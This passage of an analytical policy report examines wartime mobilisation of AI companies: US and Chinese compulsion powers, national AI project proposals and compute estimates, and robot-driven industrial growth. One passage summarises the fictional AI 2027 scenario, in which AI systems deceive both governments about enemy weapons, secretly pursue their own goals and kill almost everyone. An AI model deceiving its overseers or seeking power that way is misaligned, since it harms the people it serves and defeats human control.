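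The government can put pressure on a company by excluding it, but this did not work on Anthropic. The court noted that the company's valuation reportedly rose above $900 billion after the ban. A ban would be an even weaker threat in a war, when the state might need every capable model it could get. Compelling companies under the DPA would then look more attractive, though the government preferred not to test that power in 2026.

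### China's mobilisation law

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on 1 July 2010 and includes the requisition power that the DPA lost in 1953. It applies after a formal decision to mobilise, which normally comes from the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress. If the country faces a direct threat, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can act first and report to the legislature.

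Once China has mobilised, the authorities can requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other materials from any organisation or individual if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law exempts homes, household necessities, and the supplies of institutions such as children's homes. The state must return what it took and compensate owners for loss or damage. It can also impose special controls on whole industries, including telecommunications, energy and information networks.

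These powers clearly cover an AI company's chips and data centres. It is less certain that they cover model weights, because the law lists physical things and was written before such models existed. This uncertainty probably would not matter much, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and a company would have little chance of winning the kind of ruling that Anthropic won in California.

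China has not publicly ordered a national mobilisation under this law, so there is no record of how it works when applied to a large technology company. The government could fairly easily return a used truck and compensate its owner, but a data centre that had served thousands of businesses would be much harder to hand back, because those customers might have gone out of business or switched providers by then.

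Military-civil fusion is China's peacetime policy of getting civilian and military organisations to share technology, staff and standards, mainly through contracts, joint laboratories and public money. It differs from laws that compel companies in wartime, although people often confuse the two. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired a commission to direct it since 2017. American officials sometimes describe it as though every Chinese technology company already worked for the army.

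The public evidence about AI companies is patchier. Chinese military procurement notices show that state-owned defence groups and research institutes win many AI contracts, as do a large number of younger private firms, many of them small. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, was helping China's military and intelligence services. That year the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model.

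But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Norinco could have used the model without asking the company. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and that does not prove Meta was working for them. Showing that a company is cooperating would take evidence of contracts, joint projects or staff working on military systems. The state does not need to requisition a model that anyone can download, although it would still need chips to run it and people to improve it.

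### What a wartime state would want

A government at war would want four main things from an AI company.

| What the state wants | American powers | Chinese powers after mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Priority service | Title I orders | Requisition and industry controls |
| Compute | Title I orders and allocation; seizure of plants in wartime | Requisition of equipment and premises |
| Model weights | No clear power | Requisition, probably |
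| Staff | None over individuals | Compulsory defence service, mostly for support work |

Priority service is the easiest demand for a government to compel. The company keeps its model and staff but handles the military's requests first. The only serious dispute would be over the terms of use.

Compute is nearly as straightforward, because a data centre is a building full of equipment. Another American law, which applies only in war or when war is imminent, lets the government take over plants that refuse to fill military orders. The government would need a statute of this kind. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

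In many cases the order would go to a cloud company rather than the AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an official who gave the army priority at a cloud company could take chips away from the lab whose model the army wanted to use. Chips running today's model for analysts and drone pilots also cannot be used to train next year's, just as steel used for tanks could not go into machine tools. Title I lets the government choose between these uses, but does not help it judge which is better.

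Model weights have no close equivalent in the wartime economy of the 1940s. The government could copy them and the company would lose only their secrecy, but that secrecy is a large part of what investors are paying for. Compensation might run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Defense Production Act's definition of materials includes technical information connected with the use of materials, and a government lawyer could try to stretch it to cover weights. But a company could reasonably reply that Congress removed the power to requisition and never restored it.

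The Pentagon might get model weights more easily through better contracts. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June 2026 to give the Pentagon broad default rights over technical data and software delivered under future contracts. Supporters mainly wanted soldiers to be able to repair their equipment. Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, objected that companies would stay out of the defence market to protect their intellectual property. AI companies might escape the rule because they could show that they had developed their models with private money, and because a company that sells access over a network does not necessarily deliver the model.

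Staff are the hardest to compel. Title I of the US Defense Production Act can oblige a company to perform a service, but its engineers can resign, as many construction workers at Hanford did during the Second World War. Congress would have to pass a new law to draft people, and the draft supplies soldiers, not company staff. China's law goes further and makes most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence service, but that service consists of supporting the army, dealing with war damage and keeping order, not research.

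Even a law that assigned researchers to a laboratory would not make them work well there. At most a few thousand people can train a leading model. Many of those in the United States are foreign citizens, and rivals abroad would be glad to hire them. A wartime government could use an existing model without most of these researchers, but it would have to persuade them to help if it wanted to retrain the model or build a better one.

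## Proposals for a national AI project

A national AI project is a government-led programme that concentrates a country's compute and researchers on advanced AI. The government would bring chips, models and staff together under its own direction instead of ordering companies one at a time to supply them. As early as 2019, Martin and Halina wrote in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that calls for such a project were "thick on the ground". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had recently promised $2 billion for AI over five years.

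### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the best-known version of a national AI project in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons, might trigger this, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. The labs would then merge, more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

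He calls this a prediction, but he also argues that the alternatives are worse. In his view, a company cannot protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Competing labs cannot easily slow down when a safety test gives a worrying result, whereas a single project with a clear lead could delay its next training run by a few months. He also thinks that elected governments, not chief executives, should control the most powerful weapons.

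Aschenbrenner expects an economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of AI chips. A hundred million Nvidia H100 chips, at the power their servers drew in 2025, would need about 127 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of average American electricity output. More efficient chips would need less power, but making and running so many would still require a mobilisation of industry, not just a large research programme.

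He cites the Covid pandemic as evidence that governments can move this fast, since Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks. But Congress used much of that money to support incomes, which it could do by sending payments. It could not have built a chip factory or a power station that quickly.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

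### What the Genesis Mission pays for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, wants to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, which is quite different from Aschenbrenner's aim.

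The Genesis Mission's first $320 million, announced in December 2025, went towards preparing scientific data, training models on it and building shared computing infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. In March 2026 the Energy Department invited research teams to apply for another $293 million. Small teams could expect $500,000 to $750,000 each for nine months' work, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*.

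The department chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, including a computer model of a fusion device and a search for better ways to extract rare-earth metals. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) notes that the department now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The term makes these projects sound closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal than they are.

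The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the largest funding total. More than 15 agencies are contributing research awards, data and facilities, so some of the funding may not be new.

The Genesis Mission uses short contracts and relies on universities, so it resembles Vannevar Bush's wartime research office much more than the Manhattan Project. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed memorandums of understanding with the department in December 2025. The companies kept their own chips, models and staff rather than pooling them. By March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was no longer on the list of partners.

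### Epoch AI's estimate

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed it would spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo moon programme, 0.8 per cent, which would be $244 billion a year at 2025 prices. Levin and Maas put Apollo's peak at 0.4 per cent because they counted only the moon programme, not the whole of NASA.

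The first calculation converts three years of this spending into computing operations:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and each year it buys 30 per cent more than the year before, hence the sum in brackets. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The final 2 is there because chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones.

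The second calculation uses market data. Berg and Ho estimated that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion, and projected from Nvidia's sales that Americans would buy about $230 billion more a year. From this they derived their figure of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they say could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the same speed and precision as in the first calculation, I get about 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹.

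That would be about 10,000 times the computation that went into GPT-4, and 500 times as much as for Grok 3, the largest run at the time. On existing trends, companies would reach this scale around the end of the decade, so the project would save about two years. Pooling equipment would account for roughly half of that time, because it would increase computation four or fivefold, which is about how much the largest training runs had been growing each year.

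### Would 7.4 gigawatts be enough?

Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts for the 27 million chips is much less certain than the number of chips. In 2025, a server with eight H100s drew up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Their stated assumptions then reduce the total roughly as follows:

| Step | Power needed |
|---|---|
| 27 million chips at 1,275 watts each | 34.4 GW |
| Add 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads | 37.9 GW |
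| Multiply by 40 per cent utilisation | 15.1 GW |
| Allow for two years of efficiency gains at 40 per cent a year | 7.7 GW |

The efficiency gains are plausible because most of the chips would be newer than the H100. The utilisation step is harder to defend. A chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed usually draws far more than 40 per cent of its maximum power, because it uses energy to move data as well as to calculate. Without that step, the total is about 19 gigawatts. Servers rarely draw their rated maximum, so the true requirement is probably between that figure and the estimate that includes the step.

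The difference affects how easily the project could find electricity. Berg and Ho point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027. That would be enough if the project needed 7.4 gigawatts, but less than half of what it would need at 19. They also suggest using the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations. The act no longer allows that, although priority orders might achieve much the same thing. Splitting the training run between several sites would make it easier to power, but the sites would have to exchange data quickly enough to work as one.

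### Companies already spend more

By 2026 companies were investing on a larger scale than either historical programme. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Tom's Hardware. This is about 2.4 per cent of the GDP that Berg and Ho assumed, three times NASA's share at its peak and six times the Manhattan Project's. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion equals about two and a half days of this spending. Not all of the money goes on AI, and some of it pays for buildings in other countries, but even half of it would be a larger share of GDP than either programme took.

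*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) pointed out that private companies led in AI talent, patents and investment. A government that offered $244 billion a year would now be investing less than those companies. It would also be bidding against them for the same chips, so some of its money would only raise prices.

### When a crash programme pays

Levin and Maas call the period in which a crash programme could succeed a "runway". It begins when a problem has enough "surface area", their term for how easily researchers can divide it up. They also say AGI may have no runway, because it may depend on a final insight that takes few resources to apply. In that case, no budget could bring AGI forward by much.

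Governments can misjudge whether research has advanced far enough for a large national project to achieve AGI. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993 to build something close to AGI, when researchers had only a primitive idea of what that would take.

Levin and Maas list six signals that the runway has arrived. The assessments for late 2026 are mine.

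| Signal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers agree on sub-problems that would add up to AGI | No |
| They can predict what more resources will achieve | Partly |
| Progress depends heavily on capital | Yes |
| There are several approaches to try in parallel | Yes, though most are variations on one design |
| Experiments give quick results | Yes in programming and mathematics, less so in physical work |
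| Labs and investors act as if more money will work | Yes |

The last signal has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it telling that no AI lab had secured billions of dollars a year, because technology companies could easily have paid that much for a convincing plan. By the same test, the spending of 2026 suggests that many well-informed people think the runway is here, though they may be investing because today's models already earn money rather than because they believe more chips will produce AGI.

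Levin and Maas envisaged a crash programme 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects. That definition is now out of date, because ten times what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 would be almost a quarter of American GDP. The United States devoted a larger share than that to the Second World War but has not come close in any war since. To outspend its own companies by that margin, a state would have to mobilise its economy for AI roughly as it once did for weapons.

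Even a budget of that size could not eliminate some delays. Before a very large training run, researchers test their methods on smaller ones, and they need the results of each before they can design the next. Berg and Ho's project would increase training compute about 500-fold in two and a half years. If the researchers did this in three steps, each with a 100-day training run and two months of analysis, the sequence would take about 16 months even if nothing went wrong, and Berg and Ho note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. AI that can do research might shorten the analysis, but the researchers would still have to wait for the training runs.

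Levin and Maas also explain why a government might start too early. If officials in one country think they can sprint to AGI, they will assume a rival can too, and may begin before they are sure the runway exists. The United States kept building its atomic bomb after the German threat had gone, and a race for AGI could begin with as little evidence of a competing project.

### What a state could still add

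Companies have the money, so a state would mainly add what they cannot easily buy: a merger of rivals, faster permission to build power stations and transmission lines, and protection against foreign spies.

A merger would produce the largest training run but might not produce the best research. Competing labs try different methods, and a better manager or idea at one of them shows up in its results. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. Groves pursued several methods at once within a single project, so a merged lab could do the same. But any chips it set aside for rival methods would be unavailable for the giant training run that justified the merger.

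The case for government security is stronger. A stolen copy of the weights would give a rival most of what the project had paid for, and a company cannot vet its staff or hunt for foreign agents as an intelligence service can. Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave. But some of the labs' many foreign researchers would fail the vetting or refuse to work under those conditions. Secrecy also stops researchers from learning from outsiders' mistakes. Government secrecy might add little to this loss, because the leading labs had already stopped publishing their most important methods by 2024.

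Secrecy could do more harm by silencing people who disagree. An article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' objections to how the government was using their work. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos under instructions not to discuss his reasons. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, he said publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). A researcher leaving a classified project could go to prison for giving the public the evidence behind such a warning.

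A government project might not spread power more widely. Aschenbrenner objects to "random CEOs" having the equivalent of a nuclear button, and trusts courts, Congress and the armed forces to restrain a government. Yet the American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. A merged project could put one president in charge instead of several chief executives, who at least compete with one another. Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials and that Congress should know about the project from the start.

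### A war over Taiwan

A war between the United States and China is one of the most likely reasons for a national AI project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips the project would need. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Fighting would probably damage its factories, and a blockade could stop exports even if the factories survived.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, cites two very different estimates of the damage to chip production. One is that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for about 15 years. The post reports that users of Manifold, a prediction market, gave a 22 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. It argues that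 such a war might well begin for reasons unrelated to AI.

The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the damage to a project would depend on when the war began. In Berg and Ho's first calculation, the project has only 25 per cent of its final computing power after one year of purchases and 58 per cent after two. If a war stopped deliveries after one year, the project could still carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 75 times the size of Grok 3's. If the shortage lasted, the project's computing power would gradually fall as chips wore out.

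A cut in chip supply would also make pooling more attractive. Once a country cannot buy more chips, it can enlarge its biggest project mainly by taking them from other users. The government would then have the strongest reason to merge the labs, but its army and arms factories would also want the same chips most.

China would suffer too, because it relies on Taiwan for many of its chips and would probably lose access to American ones. The United States would still have TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. The post tentatively suggests that the United States might therefore keep much of its lead while both countries slowed down. That seems reasonable for a short war. In a longer war, the advantage would go to whichever country expanded its own chip factories faster. A peace settlement could change the balance if it gave China better access to Taiwanese chips or the machines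 that make them.

### Is a project inevitable?

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's main premises about the growth of AI but rejects his conclusion that a national project must follow. Tabarrok argues that electricity, steel and jet engines are essential to modern war, yet governments mostly buy them from private companies. The state keeps only the last few steps of production secret and leaves the rest of the industry open, since knowing how a power station works does not enable anyone to build a stealth bomber.

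On this view, whether a government takes over AI depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If an army has to add secret data, special software and its own equipment before the model is useful, it can protect those additions and leave the model with the company that made it. If the model can plan an attack or design a weapon without them, the weights themselves are the secret to protect, and the comparison with an atomic bomb is much more apt.

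I think Tabarrok is right about most military uses of AI up to 2026. For example, a stolen copy of the recognition software in Ukraine's Delta system would be of limited use without constant information from the front. Hacking is an exception, since a capable model can do a lot of damage with only ordinary tools and an internet connection. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic also suggests that a government may not be satisfied with being a customer when the supplier limits how it can use the product. But the Pentagon responded by finding another supplier, which it could do only because the labs had not merged.

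The date by which Aschenbrenner expected a national project has not passed, but by December 2026 companies had made the enormous investment he had expected from Congress, and the leading labs had not merged.

### Pacing and public ownership

Some of the companies had begun to call for coordination on the pace of AI progress rather than a race. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the labs, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, he then proposed legislation. OpenAI published a record of how well successive models predicted text, and suggested that governments and companies could use this measure to monitor the pace of progress.

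A national project is partly compatible with pacing AI development, because a government that controlled the country's only large project could slow it down without worrying about domestic competitors. It would still have to worry about China, and officials who had justified the project as a race would find it awkward to pause.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a more flexible policy proposed by the research institute RAND. RAND argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its choices open, because nobody knows how AI will develop. It would monitor who has large amounts of compute, develop ways to verify international agreements and write emergency plans. European governments are preparing for conscription in a similar way, through registration and short training courses.

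A separate movement wants the public to own AI companies, mainly out of concern about jobs and wealth. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest labs through a one-time tax and put it in a fund worth about $7 trillion. Each American would receive more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) calls the bill unlikely to become law, but reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the principle of public ownership while rejecting a 50 per cent stake. Ma (2026) reports that Trump hinted he liked the idea of government stakes, although his former AI adviser David Sacks opposed them.

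Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* objects that a government that depends on AI companies' profits will be reluctant to regulate them. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and this does not seem to have made them greener. The post argues for taxing the AI companies instead.

Ackerman's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act to take full ownership of AI companies without paying their owners. Congress would have to pass a new law to permit this. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and because the companies are worth trillions of dollars, the cost would be very large.

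Sanders's plan would not by itself create a national AI project. The labs would remain rivals with separate chips and staff, and half of their shares would belong to a fund meant to pay dividends. But if those shares carried votes, a wartime government could use them to push for a merger instead of relying on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

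## Robot factories and the limits of wartime production

A national AI project would mostly supply research, designs and plans, and people would still have to build the power stations and weapons. Robots that could do most physical work would change that. If they could also build more robots and factories, production might grow faster and faster, a process called an industrial explosion. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, try to estimate how fast this could happen, and they describe their figures as rough.

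They expect the industrial explosion to begin after AI has taken over most cognitive work, and to move more slowly. Data on how people do physical tasks is expensive to collect, and robots have been improving more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. Even with a perfect robot design, a company would need years to make millions of robots, whereas it can run millions of copies of a trained AI model at once.

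### From directed workers to robot factories

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them, while other AI systems reorganise the factory. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Roughly, more productive workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Tenfold is probably too high for a country that needs results within a year or two, because twice as many manual workers would also need more machines.

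This stage would look a lot like the mobilisation of the 1940s. If AI can do office work but not welding, a government at war would have a strong reason to move people from offices into arms plants. The share of the workforce in war industry could therefore rise before it fell.

In the next stage, robots would replace the manual workers. Many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, and together they could reproduce the whole system, though no single robot would copy itself. Humanoid robots would be useful at first because existing equipment suits the human body, but factories designed for machines would probably work better.

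The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of things. Small objects are generally quicker to make, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals. This stage depends on inventions nobody has made, so it matters much less to a state planning for a war in the next few years.

### How fast the factories could double

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the initial doubling time compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value with physical capital worth $5.4 trillion. (The note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If they had made nothing but factories and machines, they would have needed about two years to match their existing stock. This ignores the cost of labour, but automated factories can run all night, and AI managers might make them two to four times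 as productive. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price assumes the maker can spread the cost of its factory over many years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the new factories must also pay for themselves in a year, and building them quickly costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI design work lowers it to about one. The calculation also uses today's wages, which would fall once robots were common.

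The main text gives an initial doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", a difference that matters a great deal in a war.

A more detailed calculation supports the shorter figure, at least for an economy that is already automated. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The Controlled Materials Plan had tracked only three metals in a similar way, and American military planners used input-output tables after the Second World War to study how fast industry could remobilise. Binder assumes the production methods of 2017, with robots and chips in place of workers, and finds that output could double roughly every year. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years.

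An economy that can manufacture its workers could reinvest almost everything it produces, so it could grow far faster than today's economy. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Even if they consumed less, extra machines would be little use without extra workers to run them.

However, no country would start with an automated economy. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four years. Production of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions a year within a few years. A state that got human-level AI at the start of a four-year war would spend most of the war in this transition.

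Growth could then speed up, because robots should get cheaper as factories gain experience. Based on data from various industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the cost of making robots would halve after every one to five doublings of production. When robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved every three doublings, the middle of that range, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Output would rise 512-fold in a little over five years.

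Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. They think robots might eventually double in number within days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so within days and rats in about six weeks. They also extrapolate the cost curves to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power. At the optimistic end this gives a doubling time of less than a second, but the curves are unreliable that far out.

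### Wartime conversion in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a team of forecasters wrote in 2025, an arms race drives this kind of growth. In one of its two endings, an AI far more capable than any person convinces American commanders in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons. Chinese AI systems make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Large numbers of displaced workers come to build factories, following the AI's detailed instructions, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage.

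In the scenario, most of the new capacity goes to building more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The forecasters estimate that the zones would double in about a year on their own, and faster while they can buy from the ordinary economy. The AI systems are secretly pursuing their own goals, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

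The forecasters base their forecast on the conversion of factories in the Second World War. In it, existing plants switch to making robots, which help to build better factories, which make better robots. They guess that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as in the 1940s, which would shorten the 21 months that American industry needed to reach its peak to about four.

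Even a much smaller change took longer in recent years. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that Willow Run reached full output three years after the government's request, and explains why a superintelligence might manage such a change in one year. Its author, a member of the AI 2027 team, is sceptical of this, though only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

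The forecasters also point out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steel mills, mines and parts plants that supply the factory are heavy too, and cars can't do the work of machine tools. Davidson and Hadshar's first method avoids part of this problem by counting only the value that manufacturers add.

The 1940s offer some evidence that a single industry can grow very fast. Denain and Rivière calculate that American output of fighter aircraft grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, doubling about every eight months, and that tank output grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling in under six months. But those industries took workers, steel and factory space from the rest of the economy, and an industrial explosion could do that only at the start. Once the robot economy was as large as the ordinary one, it would have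 to expand its own mines and power stations as fast as its factories.

Denain and Rivière project much slower growth in robot production than AI 2027 does. They assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work. By the end of 2030, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. AI 2027 projects 12 million robots a year two years earlier. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots. The gap shows how much AI 2027's speed depends on superintelligence.

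### What happens to the old limits

In the 1940s, about half of each workforce had to stay in civilian jobs. Full automation would remove that limit, and the size of the war effort would then depend on energy, materials, machines and the time needed to build more machines.

In an automated economy, arms production would no longer depend on feeding civilians. When Britain rationed food, it had to leave people enough to work on, since hungry workers produce less. Food for civilians would still use land, energy and machine time in an automated economy, but a government could cut consumption much further than any did in the world wars without losing output. The remaining restraints would be political and moral, and the political ones might be weaker if the state no longer needed its people as soldiers or workers.

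Expanding robot factories would not necessarily require deep cuts to civilian goods. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine automated factories that can double in two years. If a quarter of them made things other than more factories, doubling would take about two and a half years. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to people.

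The military burden would become a poor measure of mobilisation, because a new factory usually counts as investment rather than military spending. A state could devote almost all its output to building factories it meant to switch to weapons later, and its military burden would be close to zero until it switched.

### Weapons now or factories first

A toy example with invented figures shows why a state might wait. Its automated economy has capital worth K. If it reinvests all its output, its capital grows at a rate a. Otherwise it can make weapons worth aK a year. It expects a war to be decided in H years and wants as many weapons as possible by then. If it reinvests everything for s years and makes only weapons after that, it ends with

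W = a × K × e^(as) × (H − s)

The state has K × e^(as) of capital when it switches to weapons at time s, and H − s years left to make them. It makes the most weapons, W, when s = H − 1/a, so it should switch 1/a years before the end. A factory takes 1/a years to produce its own value, so one built any later makes fewer weapons than the state could have made with the same resources.

With a doubling time of one year, a is 0.69 and 1/a is about 1.44 years. If H is four years, the state should reinvest for the first 2.56 years, which increases its capital from K to 5.9K, and then make weapons for the remaining 1.44 years. It would end with 5.9K of weapons, compared with 2.8K if it had made weapons from the start.

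With a doubling time of twenty years, 1/a is about 29 years, far longer than the war, so the state should make weapons at once. The United States nevertheless built aircraft plants before it built most of its aircraft. This was worthwhile because the aircraft industry could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, and so doubled much faster than the economy as a whole.

The long build-up is risky because the enemy may attack before it is finished. The table compares how four plans, all with a doubling time of one year, perform depending on when the attack comes.

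| Plan | Weapons after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weapons from the start | 0.7K | 1.4K | 2.8K |
| Reinvest for 0.56 years, then only weapons | 0.5K | 1.5K | 3.5K |
| Put a quarter of output into weapons for 2.56 years, then all of it | 0.2K | 0.6K | 4.7K |
| Reinvest everything for 2.56 years, then only weapons | 0 | 0 | 5.9K |

The best plan for a four-year war leaves the state with no new weapons if the attack comes after two years. Putting a quarter of output into weapons from the start reduces the final stock by a fifth but gives the state some weapons in the meantime. A state that expected to fight within two years would do best to switch to making weapons after about half a year, although it would gain little over making them throughout.

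If one country's factories are doubling every year and its rival's are not, the rival can work out that its best chance is to attack before the first country switches from building factories to making weapons. Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that a country about to fall hopelessly behind in the race to superintelligence might consider striking the leader's data centres. A country with many nuclear weapons or strong existing forces could keep reinvesting in factories for longer, because it would be dangerous to attack even without new weapons.

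Two rivals that both felt safe might therefore look fairly peaceful for a couple of years, doing a great deal of construction but making few new weapons, and then arm very quickly. Anyone judging their intentions from military budgets would get very little warning.

### Materials, energy and chips

Binder argues that limited natural resources would not prevent an industrial explosion. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would double about every two years at today's costs.

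MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that getting 100 times today's energy from solar panels would take 20 billion tons of copper, about three times the known reserves and estimated resources. They expect better mining technology to make poorer ores usable. An economy that had doubled only four times would need far less copper, so the world would probably not run out during a short war.

A single country could still run out of a cheap input if an enemy cut off the supply, as the United States found with rubber. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth. But a blockade of Taiwan might, for a time, leave too few advanced chips at any price, and robots would need them to see and plan.

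The scarcest mechanical part in humanoid robots is the reducer, a precision gear that lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other customers. They think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip factories. But new capacity takes time to build, and much of the expansion is in China, which would be a problem for any country at war with it.

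### Construction and attack

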